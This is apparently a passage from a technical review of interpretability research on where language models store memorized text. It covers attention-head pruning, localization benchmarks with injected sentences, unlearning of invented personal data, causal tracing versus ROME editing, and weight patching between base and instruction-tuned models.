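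A better control would use non-memorized text that the model continues as confidently as memorized text, and measure whether the model's own 50-token continuation stays the same after the bypass. If those continuations changed as often as the recitations did, the upper layers would matter for long, exact continuations in general. Eichin and colleagues similarly measured the share of generated control tokens that changed after they set weights to zero, but they didn't match the control passages for confidence.

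Even a selective effect would not show whether the upper layers store the text or only help the model output it. To test this, researchers could replace the upper attention layers with those of a matching model that had never seen the passage. The replacement layers would still perform the usual functions of attention but would contain nothing learned from the passage. If the model could still recite it, the text would have to be stored outside the layers that were replaced.

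Huang and colleagues' pair of Pythia models allows nearly this comparison. The control model's attention weights were a poor substitute only in layers 1 and 4, both in the lower half of a 12-layer model. This favours the idea that late attention mostly helps with output, though the evidence comes from one small model and passages the researchers inserted themselves.

### Pruning heads that a benchmark doesn't need

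In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed individual heads from all over the model rather than disabling whole layers. They looked for heads the model didn't need for a language benchmark, set those heads' outputs to zero (pruning), and counted how many memorized sequences the model could still recite.

To choose the heads, they gave each head $h$ a gate that was either open or closed, and an adjustable number $\alpha_h$ that controlled it. The gate stays open as long as $\sigma(\alpha_h)$, which converts $\alpha_h$ into a value between 0 and 1, is above 0.5. The model's own weights stayed fixed while training adjusted the gates to minimize

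$$\max(0,\ L_{\text{gated}} - L_{\text{orig}}) + \lambda\sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h),$$

where $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the intact model's loss on the benchmark text and $L_{\text{gated}}$ is the loss with some gates closed. The second term pushes every gate towards closing. The first term pushes back only when the pruned model predicts the benchmark text worse than the intact one. After 1,000 training steps, the researchers kept the set of gates that had given the lowest loss relative to the intact model on any batch of eight texts. Memorized passages played no part in the choice.

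They did this separately for two benchmarks, WikiText-103 and LAMBADA, using different texts to choose the heads and to compute the final scores. The models were GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, and two Pythia models. For each Pythia model, they drew 20,000 sequences from the published list of memorized text. For GPT-2 XL, they found between 4,800 and 5,590 sequences by searching OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of its training data. The prompt and continuation always had the same length, so the 16-token test required 16 correct tokens after a 16-token prompt.

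The table gives the percentage of memorized sequences that each model could still reproduce. The first figure in each cell is for pruning the chosen heads, and the second is the average of five runs with the same number of random heads pruned.

| Model | Benchmark used to choose heads | Heads removed | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | WikiText | 729 of 1,200 | 5.6 / 2.5 | 8.5 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 19.0 |
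| Pythia 2.8B | WikiText | 396 of 1,024 | 23.6 / 26.8 | 14.4 / 21.6 | 23.9 / 23.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | WikiText | 374 of 1,024 | 21.1 / 24.5 | 17.5 / 23.8 | 21.0 / 21.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | LAMBADA | 558 of 1,200 | 23.9 / 2.5 | 20.5 / 6.0 | 45.8 / 19.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | LAMBADA | 249 of 1,024 | 40.5 / 39.9 | 35.0 / 36.6 | 52.1 / 58.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | LAMBADA | 244 of 1,024 | 42.5 / 51.5 | 36.1 / 37.5 | 55.5 / 56.6 |

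Pruning stopped between 44% and 94% of the recitations. In every row, more recitations survived the removal of the chosen heads at 50 tokens than at 32, although the model had to produce more text. A longer prompt may make the passage easier to identify, as it did when Carlini and colleagues extracted text using more context. Sequences that pass a 50-token test may also be especially well memorized.

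Some of the counts look doubtful. The random results for GPT-2 XL are identical in the two halves of the table, even though one condition removed 171 more heads, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake. Both Pythia models start from exactly 20,000 recited sequences at all three lengths, which is odd because the published list is based on 32-token prompts only, and Eichin's group couldn't reproduce all of the sequences they drew from it. The researchers may have filtered their sample, but they don't say so.

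The choice of heads mattered far more for the benchmarks. Perplexity, the usual score on WikiText, is the exponential of the average loss per token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Score | Intact | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | WikiText perplexity | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
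| Pythia 2.8B | WikiText perplexity | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
| Pythia 6.9B | WikiText perplexity | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |
| GPT-2 XL | LAMBADA accuracy | 61.3% | 61.5% | 20.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | LAMBADA accuracy | 74.9% | 75.4% | 36.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | LAMBADA accuracy | 78.1% | 77.6% | 41.0% |

Perplexity on LAMBADA also changed by less than 1 when the chosen heads were removed. In the Pythia models, careful pruning preserved the benchmark scores that random pruning ruined, but both reduced recitation by similar amounts. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro write that which heads are removed matters as much as how many. That is true of the benchmark scores, but recitation in Pythia depended mainly on how many heads were removed.

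They take the success of removing different sets of heads as evidence that memorization is distributed across the attention mechanism. The results from randomly selected heads support this more strongly than those from deliberately chosen heads, because they make it unlikely that recitation depends on one particular group of expendable heads. But one would also expect these results if removing a quarter or more of a model's heads disrupted any long, exact continuation, wherever its content was stored.

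The preserved benchmark scores don't rule out damage to the model's other abilities. Training the gates on WikiText protects only the model's predictions of WikiText, and the improvement in perplexity suggests that the procedure partly adapted the model to that benchmark. Each pruned model was tested only on the benchmark used to select its heads, so a model pruned for Wikipedia text may have become much worse at code, emails or legal notices. The loss on ordinary text from the same sources as the memorized sequences would be a more useful measure of the damage.

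### What pruning does to the model's confidence

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that many heads with sharply focused attention together make the model more likely to produce the memorized token, and that pruning weakens this effect. They counted how often a head gave more than 95% of its attention to one position. Before pruning, this happened 1.40 times as often on memorized text as on other text in Pythia 2.8B, and 1.76 times as often in GPT-2 XL. Focused heads also attended to the same position more often on memorized text. After pruning for WikiText, the ratios fell to 1.22 in Pythia 2.8B and 1.32 in GPT-2 XL.

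The researchers describe pruning as having a selective effect on memorization, and the gap between the two highest logits seems to support them. In Pythia 2.8B, pruning reduced this gap from 8.79 to 3.60 for memorized sequences but only from 2.01 to 1.86 for others. A gap of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as likely as the second, while a gap of 3.60 makes it about 37 times as likely.

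However, they averaged the gap over all the positions the model generated. Once a pruned model leaves a memorized passage, it is writing ordinary text, for which a small gap is normal. Suppose the gap stayed at 8.79 during recitation and was 1.86 everywhere else. An average of 3.60 would then require only that 25% of the generated tokens still belonged to recitations:

$$0.25 \times 8.79 + 0.75 \times 1.86 \approx 3.6.$$

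The loss of confidence could therefore result from the broken recitations instead of causing them. Measuring the gap while supplying the correct preceding tokens would avoid this problem.

The paper acknowledges that its evidence for the mechanism is correlational and leaves a comparison with equally predictable non-memorized text to future work. It also doesn't claim that pruning erases the memorized text. The remaining weights are unchanged, and longer prompts or random sampling might still recover it.

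### Guessed text and recalled text

*Guess or Recall?* proposes that the studies disagree about layers because they examined different kinds of memorized text. For the paper, researchers trained classifiers to recognize kinds of memorization from the attention weights of Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. For a 64-token passage, a head's attention weights form a 64-by-64 grid showing how much each token draws on each earlier one. The researchers combined the grids from all the heads in a layer into one, then gave the combined grids to a convolutional neural network, a type often used to find patterns in images.

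They tried 54 ways of dividing passages into classes and found that the classifiers learned a three-class division best. "Guess" contains memorized passages whose continuation overlaps so heavily with the prompt that about half of the continuation is predictable. "Recall" contains all other memorized passages, and the third class contains non-memorized text.

The researchers scored each division by its worst class, using F1, a measure that penalizes both missed members and false ones. The three-class division scored 89.0%, against 64.7% for the division by Prashanth and colleagues, which separates rare from repeated passages. Three classes are easier to learn than four, but with scores adjusted for chance, the new division still scored 83.6%, against 63.7% for the best four-class division. The researchers conclude that memorizing a rare passage doesn't involve a distinct attention mechanism.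 This conclusion is compatible with the differences Eichin's group found during training, since passages with different histories can end up being recited the same way.

The researchers used a variant of the gradient to trace each classifier's decision back to the attention weights and see which layers distinguished the classes. In Pythia 12B, the evidence for Guess peaked at layer 6, where diagonal lines in the grid linked repeated text to its earlier copy. The evidence for Recall peaked at the final layer and came mostly from links between each token and the few tokens before it. Non-memorized text stood out most in the middle layers.

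The researchers also report that 54% of the samples in Stoehr's dataset are code, which often follows a predictable pattern. They think the attention head that Stoehr and colleagues found in a lower layer mostly helps with guessed text, while the upper layers that Menta and colleagues bypassed are needed for recalled text.

Guessed text can't account for all the lower-layer evidence, because Eichin and colleagues found the same pattern even without code and repetitive passages. It may still have contributed to Stoehr's result.

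The definition of the Guess class also partly determines where its pattern appears. The researchers put passages in this class because their continuations resemble their prompts, and the classifier then found attention between the matching parts. Repetitive text from outside the training data might produce the same diagonal lines. The method also subtracts evidence that the classes share, so a layer that is necessary for every kind of text can receive a low score. The low scores for non-memorized text in the upper layers therefore don't show that the model can predict such text without those layers.

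This evidence is correlational because the researchers used classifiers without intervening on the model. It also covers only attention, while other experiments suggest that much of the stored content is in the MLP blocks. The researchers propose repeating Menta's bypass separately for each kind of memorized text. If their explanation is right, bypassing the last layers should stop the model from reproducing recalled passages much more often than guessed ones, provided that its initial confidence is similar for both groups.

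## Testing localization methods when the location is known

Nobody knows in advance where GPT-Neo or Pythia stores a passage, so researchers can't check whether a method has found the right weights or edges. To address this, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) trained new sentences into weights they had chosen, then tested whether five methods could find those weights. Their paper, *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, also tests the methods on text that models had memorized during pretraining.

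### Hiding a sentence in 307 neurons

The tests cover only MLP blocks, which compute

$$h = \sigma(Wx), \qquad o = Vh = \sum_i h_i v_i.$$

Here $x$ is the block's input, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is that neuron's column of $V$. An active neuron adds a multiple of its $v_i$ to the residual stream.

For the injection benchmark, the researchers used 156 sentences, each defining something that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data predates 2021. For each sentence, they took a separate copy of the model, picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the vectors $v_i$ across all layers, froze every other weight, and trained the chosen vectors until the loss fell below 0.05.

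A localization method then scores every neuron and selects the top $k$% in each layer. If $\Gamma$ is the set of neurons whose vectors the researchers trained and $\hat\Gamma$ is the set the method selects, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\Gamma\cap\hat\Gamma|}{|\Gamma|}.$$

GPT-2 XL has 48 MLP blocks with 6,400 neurons each, so an injection into 0.1% of the neurons uses about 307. A random selection of the same size would usually contain none of these neurons.

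### Five ways to score a neuron

Integrated gradients is the only gradient method of the five. It applies the formula given earlier to the neurons of one layer, with zeros as the baseline and the probability of the correct next token as the output. A neuron's score is its average credit over the tokens of the continuation.

Zero-Out sets one neuron at a time to zero and records how much the loss on the passage rises. This involves no approximation, but it took 8.5 hours for a single passage on Pythia 6.9B, compared with 43 minutes for integrated gradients.

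Slimming and Hard Concrete come from research on shrinking networks. Both multiply each neuron's activation by an adjustable mask value $m_i$ and keep the model's own weights fixed. Slimming then looks for the mask that minimizes

$$\ell(x;m) + \lambda\sum_i |m_i|,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the memorized passage. The second term pushes every mask value towards zero, so a neuron should keep a high value only if the passage needs it. Many neurons end up with intermediate values, though removing a neuron is all or nothing. Hard Concrete adds random noise during training in a way that drives the values towards 0 or 1. Slimming took 12 seconds per passage and Hard Concrete about a minute.

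The last method, Activations, multiplies $|h_i|$ by the length of $v_i$. The product is the size of the neuron's contribution to the residual stream, whether or not that contribution helps the recitation.

Chang and colleagues didn't test the plain weight gradients that Stoehr's group used on GPT-Neo, but the single-layer formula from earlier suggests they would perform much like Activations. The gradient for $v_i$ is $h_i$ times the gradient at the block's output, which is the same for every neuron in the block. At any one position, ranking neurons by gradient size is therefore the same as ranking them by $|h_i|$, which is close to what Activations does. The ranking could differ over a whole passage, so this is only a prediction.

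### How many of the hidden neurons the methods found

The table gives recall in percent when the injection used 0.1% of neurons and the method selected 0.1%.

| Method | Kind | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | learned mask | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | learned mask | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-Out | direct removal | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | not run |
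| Integrated gradients | gradient | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | size of output | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random | | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On GPT-2 XL, Hard Concrete found about 146 of the 307 neurons, and integrated gradients found about 42. All the methods did far better than chance. On the smallest model, integrated gradients, Zero-Out and the learned masks did about equally well. Only the masks kept most of their accuracy on the larger models.

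Chang and colleagues think the masks do better because they evaluate many neurons together, while the other methods score each neuron separately. In the max network, for example, Zero-Out would score both paths zero, while a mask would have to keep at least one path but might well drop the other, as ACDC did. Even a good mask can therefore miss a neuron that holds a spare copy.

More than half of the neurons Hard Concrete selected on GPT-2 XL were ones the researchers hadn't trained. Some of these may be mistakes only by the benchmark's definition. To recite a definition of the Gamma variant, a model also needs neurons it already used for English and for viruses. A mask that keeps them correctly includes neurons the recitation needs, but recall measures only whether the method found where training put the new sentence. Some of the vectors chosen for training may also have ended up doing nothing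 important. The researchers acknowledge this and point out that recall was higher with 0.1% of neurons than with 1%, as expected if a smaller set has fewer unimportant neurons.

### Removing neurons from a pretrained model

For the deletion benchmark, the researchers collected 505 memorized sequences for each of the two Pythia models. A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, reproduced the next 48 with at most 20 characters of difference. For GPT-2 XL, they found 105 sequences by hand, including famous speeches, Bible verses, the signs of the zodiac and a software licence.

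The true location of the memorized text is unknown here, so they set the selected neurons to zero in every layer except the lowest and checked what the model could still recite. They preferred this to editing the weights because an edit can work even when it is made in the wrong place. The score is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding text, so an early mistake doesn't affect the later predictions, unlike in the exact-match tests.

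Each cell below gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5% of neurons. The first number is for the target sequence, and the second is the average for the other memorized sequences.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | not run |
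| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

The learned masks lead on both benchmarks, but the order of the methods below them differs. Activations is last in every column here, although it beat integrated gradients on both Pythia models in the injection results above. Chang and colleagues, however, report that both benchmarks rank the methods in the same order.

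Integrated gradients does the least harm to other memorized text, but it also removes less of the target. A fairer comparison uses Hard Concrete at 0.1% of neurons and integrated gradients at 0.5%, where the two remove similar amounts. Neither method is consistently more selective at these settings. On Pythia 6.9B, Hard Concrete lowers memorization of the target by 29.2 points and of the other sequences by 3.8, which makes it about as selective as integrated gradients. On Pythia 2.8B, the figures for Hard Concrete are 29.0 and 3.7, and integrated gradients is clearly more selective.

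The 14.7-point fall on other memorized sequences means that about 7 of 48 tokens go wrong on average, enough for many of these sequences to fail a strict recitation test. In the same condition, perplexity on random text from the Pile rose by about 10% from a baseline of 5.24. These measures aren't directly comparable, but such a mild effect on general text shouldn't come with so many changes to confident predictions. The result suggests that memorized sequences share neurons that matter less for ordinary text.

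In GPT-2 XL, removing the neurons for one passage also damaged the model's memory of related passages. Removing those for one postal address affected other addresses, and there was similar interference among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Hard Concrete may be failing to separate the neurons for different passages, or the model may use the same neurons for related text. The researchers leave this open, and the deletion benchmark can't distinguish between the two explanations. The injection benchmark could have helped if they had injected several related sentences into separate sets of neurons in one model, but they injected each sentence into a separate model.

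They also tested whether a passage is stored in one layer. Removing 0.1% of the neurons from each of 47 layers of GPT-2 XL erased more of the target passage than removing the same total from any single layer except the lowest, where removal damaged all the sequences. They conclude that the memory is spread over many layers. The comparison somewhat favours that conclusion, because taking 300 neurons from one layer means including much lower-ranked ones, while taking six from each layer uses only the highest-ranked.

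### Why these tests can't score a circuit

Chang and colleagues did not test attention, individual weights or path patching. They assumed that memorized text is stored mainly in MLP blocks. Much of the evidence supports this assumption, but Eichin's group later found that most of the highest-scoring weights in Pythia were in attention layers.

The injection benchmark could test a circuit method only if the injection were changed. In the circuits that Lasy's group searched for, an MLP block is a single component, and all its neurons send their output along the same edges. An edge score can therefore identify a block but not a neuron inside it. The benchmark spreads the chosen neurons evenly over the whole model, so every block holds about the same share of the injected sentence. The correct answer for a circuit method would then be every block, and a method that simply selected them all would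 look perfect.

Injected text also may not resemble memorized text. These models were trained repeatedly on one sentence with almost all their weights frozen. In pretraining, a passage appears among billions of other tokens, and training can change any weight to fit it and keeps adjusting those weights for other text afterwards. Huang's group came closer to this when they mixed new passages into Pythia's continued training to study triggers, but they did not restrict where the model stored them.

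### Memorized labels in known layers

In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) compared four methods of locating memories at a coarser level, that of whole layers. They trained GPT-Neo 125M and three other 12-layer models on 12 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In each task, 15% of the training examples had a wrong label, which the model could learn only by memorizing it.

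Two of the methods replace layers. In layer swapping, the new layers come from a model trained on the correct labels. In layer retraining, the researchers reset layers to their state before the task, then train them on correctly labelled examples only. If the model then stops giving the wrong labels, the replaced layers probably mattered for memorizing them. The third method adds up the absolute weight gradients in each layer, and is closest to what Stoehr's group did. In the fourth, the researchers train a small classifier to tell from a layer's activations whether an example has a wrong label, and attribute memorization to the layers where the classifier improves.

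Dankers and Titov tested the methods by training only two neighbouring layers on the task with wrong labels, while training the whole model on another task. Swapping and retraining almost always ranked one of the two layers first. Gradients and the classifier did so just over 60% of the time, against about 17% for a random guess. On Pythia, gradients were barely better than guessing. Dankers and Titov warn that the setup favours swapping and retraining, because it confines the memory to whole layers and those methods replace whole layers. Still, the experiment directly tests weight gradients against a known answer, and they performed rather badly even though the test was only about layers.

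With all layers free to change, the methods partly agreed. Gradients gave results similar to swapping and retraining. The classifier put more weight on higher layers and agreed only weakly with the gradients. For most models and tasks, replacing any single layer had less than 15% of the effect of replacing all 12. In two tasks examined closely, fully removing the wrong labels took 7 to 10 layers. Lower layers mattered more on average, especially in tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

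Their explanation for the lower layers applies to recited text too. The activations for a mislabelled example moved gradually from the true class towards the false one, starting in the lowest layers. Replacing those layers stops the movement early, whereas the upper layers receive activations that are already close to the false class. Replacing early layers would therefore have more effect even if every layer contributed equally. Agreement between swapping and retraining is thus weaker evidence for a location than it seems, since both favour early layers for the same reason.

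The memorized items in this study are single labels for whole sentences, and Dankers and Titov note that long verbatim passages may behave differently.

### Personal data in fixed masks

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made the injection more realistic in *LACUNA*. They continued the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights on a mixture of ordinary text and the details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and driving licence numbers. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change every weight. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the eligible weights, the models didn't memorize enough of the data to be useful.

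The researchers then applied unlearning methods and measured which weights changed. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that a random weight from the target mask ranks above a random weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 but still cut the share of correct tokens in the answers to 17.7%. A method given the locations of the target weights scored 0.915 and left only 1.6% of the tokens correct.

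The low scores are weaker evidence against two other methods, MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which restrict their changes to selected parts of the model. A random mask puts the same share of target weights in every part, so no choice of parts could raise the score. Boglioni and colleagues also checked precision within the selected parts, and it was no better.

They didn't test circuit discovery, and the scattered masks would create the same difficulty as the scattered neurons in the injection benchmark. But in early trials they tried masks made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons, and the models memorized about as much as with the scattered masks. A benchmark with masks like these, confined to a few heads and MLP blocks, could score weight rankings and circuits against the same known location.

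No published benchmark seems to do this yet. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) comes close in one respect by comparing gradient-based localization with circuit methods, including one based on EAP. But it compares them on arithmetic, so its results provide little evidence of where a model stores memorized text.

### What Hubble would add

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, with 1 or 8 billion weights, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of text. They trained the "standard" model in each pair only on ordinary web text, and the "perturbed" model on the same text with additions, including book passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each addition to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed matching documents from the rest of the data.

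The additions with zero copies are text that the model never saw but that is of the same kind as the memorized text. The GPT-Neo studies lacked this control. If a weight ranking or a circuit came out the same for biographies with 64 copies and biographies with none, it would reflect how the model handles biographies in general rather than memorization. Researchers can also use the standard model as a control by giving it the same passage.

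In some Hubble runs, Wei and colleagues inserted the extra text only during the first quarter of training, and the finished model no longer showed memorization of it. This fits the account of forgetting that Eichin's group proposed for repeated passages. Researchers could compare passages with different numbers of copies in the same runs to check whether rare ones really survive better.

Running the weight methods on Hubble would be easy. The models, checkpoints and data are public, and one backward pass on the 1-billion-weight model produces about 4 gigabytes of gradients. Circuit discovery needs pairs of prompts, which the templated biographies could supply. Each invented person has a random identification code that no model could guess. A researcher could pair a person whose biography appeared 256 times with one who never appeared, give the model each biography up to the code, and look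 for the edges responsible for the difference in its output. The two prompts would need the same number of tokens, because EAP-IG mixes them position by position. Using these biographies would avoid the doubt about Lasy's pairs, where the edges might only determine whether the model outputs "." or "who".

None of this would reveal where the text is, because Hubble controlled what the model saw and how often, but not which weights changed. Comparing the standard and perturbed models weight by weight wouldn't reveal it either, because small differences early in training can grow. The perturbed model was also trained on some 818,000 insertions, so a changed weight couldn't be traced to a particular passage.

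To know the location, researchers would have to train a model further with masks. They could take a standard Hubble model, mix new passages into ordinary text, and let those passages change only, say, two heads and one MLP block. They could then rank components by both methods, summing the weight scores within each component for weight gradients and the scores of the edges leaving it for circuit discovery. Even a perfect circuit would include other components, because the model still needs heads elsewhere to process the prompt. A fair test would therefore score each method by how much higher it ranks the chosen components for the new passages than for similar text the model has never seen.

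## Whether the part that matters in a run is the part to change

Neither GPT-Neo study compared a full ranking from activations with one from weights for the same passages. Two other studies made similar comparisons, but not for recited paragraphs. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layers that matter when a model recalls a short fact are the best ones to edit. Sun and colleagues used instructions such as "answer in capital letters" to compare the effects of copying activations and copying weights between two models.

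### Tracing a fact and editing it

Causal tracing is a form of denoising. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which lowers the probability to 0.001. They then run the noised prompt again, but put back some of the activations from the ordinary run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

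$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If the restored activations raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. Hase and colleagues restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time and scored each layer by its largest effect at any position in the prompt.

They mainly edited with ROME, a method that alters the output matrix of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer. ROME's developers chose layer 6 as the default for GPT-J because tracing effects, averaged over many facts, pointed to the early-to-middle layers. If tracing is a good guide to where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work best on facts with a strong tracing effect at that layer.

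The test used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and CounterFact, a dataset that pairs simple facts with false alternatives. From about a tenth of the dataset, the researchers kept the 652 facts that the model completed correctly. They edited each fact separately at nine different layers and measured success with a rewrite score:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false})-p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

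A score of 1 means that the model has become certain of the false answer.

The tracing effect barely predicted how well an edit worked. At layer 6, its correlation with the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with a strong tracing effect there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, the tracing effect alone predicted rewrite scores with an $R^2$ of 0.016, compared with 0.947 for the choice of layer alone and 0.948 for both together.

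These figures slightly overstate how clear the result is. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict. The 0.947 probably reflects mostly the difference between the last layer and the others. Paraphrased prompts give a better comparison because the choice of layer explained only 28% of the variation in ROME's success on them, which left more for tracing to explain. Adding the tracing effect still raised the share explained to only 30%.

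Some of the tracing effects must also be noisy. The researchers counted a fact as known if the right answer appeared anywhere in the model's next 36 tokens. For a quarter of the facts, the right answer had a probability below 2% as the next token, and a share of such a small probability is hard to measure well. But dropping those facts in a separate experiment on erasing knowledge did not make tracing more useful.

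The result also held for a second dataset, for GPT-2 XL and for a version of tracing that sets activations to zero. The researchers separately examined 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a link should have been easiest to find. For these, adding the tracing effect raised $R^2$ from 0.927 to 0.929.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Suppose that, after "Paris is located in", an MLP block in layer 5 raises the logit of "France" by 4 relative to "Italy", and a block in layer 12 adds nothing to either. Tracing correctly identifies layer 5, because restoring its output brings back the right answer. But an engineer could edit layer 12 to raise "Italy" by 6. The logit of "Italy" would then be higher by 2, and the model would give the false answer, even though layer 5 would still raise "France" by 4.

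Hase and colleagues suggest much the same explanation, that one layer can override what others have added to the residual stream. They hypothesize that many layers *could* store a fact, and some happen to do so. But they also point out that later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones, so the position of an edit should have mattered more than it did. They left this difficulty unresolved.

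On this account, the tracing results can be accurate even if they disagree with the rewrite scores. Tracing measures where the activations carry information about the fact during a run, while the rewrite score measures where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with showing that MLP activations at the last token of the subject ("le" in "Needle") are important for recalling facts, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token.

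Their result is stronger evidence against choosing a layer separately for each fact than against ROME's fixed default layer, which worked very well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that localization is only a starting point, because a model may represent the same information redundantly in many components. Yet in the survey's worked example of ROME, the editor traces the unwanted association to one MLP block and then edits that block. In GPT-J, choosing the layer this way would have had almost no benefit.

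The result also casts doubt on the common practice of confirming where text is stored by editing that location. If an edit can succeed almost anywhere, its success in one place is little evidence that the text was stored there. In Stoehr's retraining test on GPT-Neo, for example, the new weights could have overridden text stored elsewhere, which would fit Huang's finding that altered prompts often recovered the paragraphs.

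Hase and colleagues did not test weight gradients as a guide to editing. Gradients should predict how well small edits work better than tracing does, but that wouldn't make them better evidence of where a fact or a paragraph was stored.

### Making the edit more like the trace

Tracing also differs from ROME in that it tries to recover the true answer from a noised prompt, whereas ROME tries to produce a false answer from an ordinary one. To see whether these differences had hidden a connection, Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit. They made each kind with ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads the change over several layers), and ordinary fine-tuning of either one MLP layer or five. The table gives the largest increase in $R^2$ that any of these methods showed from adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer.

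| Edit | What it tries to do | Largest increase in $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | make a false answer likely | 0.002 |
| Tracing Reversal | make the model give the answer it gave to the noised prompt | 0.015 |
| Fact Erasure | make the true answer unlikely | 0.003 |
| Fact Amplification | make the true answer more likely | 0.011 |
| Fact Forcing | make the true answer likely despite a noised prompt | 0.032 |

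Fact Erasure is the closest of these to unlearning a memorized paragraph. An edit can erase an answer by overriding it, without finding the stored fact. In the Paris example, lowering "France" by 5 in layer 12 would be enough. The rewrite score doesn't show whether an edit removed the fact or only overrode the answer.

Fact Forcing copies the design of tracing most closely, and it's the only edit for which tracing was noticeably useful. Tracing results increased the share of variation explained by 0.032 when five layers were fine-tuned and by 0.027 when one was. The researchers attribute the difference from other edits to the noised prompt, since changing the target answer or the direction of the edit made little difference in the other experiments. In the five-layer case, the choice of layer left about 37% of the variation unexplained, and tracing accounted for roughly a tenth of that. The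 connection is real but weak, and nobody would have a practical reason to make this edit.

In comparisons on GPT-Neo, most of the disagreement between the two methods might remain even if researchers gave both the same passages and measured the same outcome.

### Copying weights between two models

Sun and colleagues compared activations and weights more directly, using pairs of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights. Each pair consisted of a base model and a tuned model, which had further training to follow instructions. The two have the same architecture, so an experimenter can copy any component's weights from one into the same place in the other.

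The researchers tested six kinds of instruction, such as avoiding commas or writing only in capitals. Following these instructions affects a whole response, so the probability of a single next token is a poor measure, and they looked for an internal signal instead. They ran the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and took the average difference in the residual stream at one layer. They chose the layer where adding this difference to the base model was most effective at making it follow the instruction. In the 3-billion-weight model, this was usually layer 17 of 28. The signal $F$ is the similarity between a model's residual stream and that average difference.

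Weight patching copies the weights of one component $c$ into the base model, gives it a prompt $x$ that includes the instruction, and measures how much of the signal appears:

$$E_w(c)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ copied},\,x)-F(\text{base},\,x)}{F(\text{tuned},\,x)-F(\text{base},\,x)}\right]$$

A component is either an attention head or a single MLP neuron. For comparison, the researchers ran activation patching with the same prompt and score, but copied the component's activations from the tuned model's run and left the base model's weights unchanged.

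In a layer that simply multiplies its input by a matrix, the base model computes $Wz$ and the tuned model computes $W'z'$. Copying the activations therefore changes the output by

$$W'z'-Wz=(W'-W)z+W'(z'-z),$$

while copying the weights changes it by $(W'-W)z$ alone. The extra part, $W'(z'-z)$, comes from changes earlier in the model that the layer is passing on.

Suppose an early component multiplies its input by 1 in the base model and by 3 in the tuned one, and a late component doubles the result in both. With an input of 1, the base model's output is 2 and the tuned model's is 6.

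| Copied into the base model | Output | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Early component's weights | 6 | 1 |
| Late component's weights | 2 | 0 |
| Early component's activation | 6 | 1 |
| Late component's activation | 6 | 1 |

Activation patching gives the late component the maximum score, even though training never changed it. Both methods are right about this network, because the late component carries the whole signal but only the early component's weights contain what the model learned.

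### A quicker estimate from gradients

Copying one neuron at a time is very slow. The first-order version replaces the copying with an estimate:

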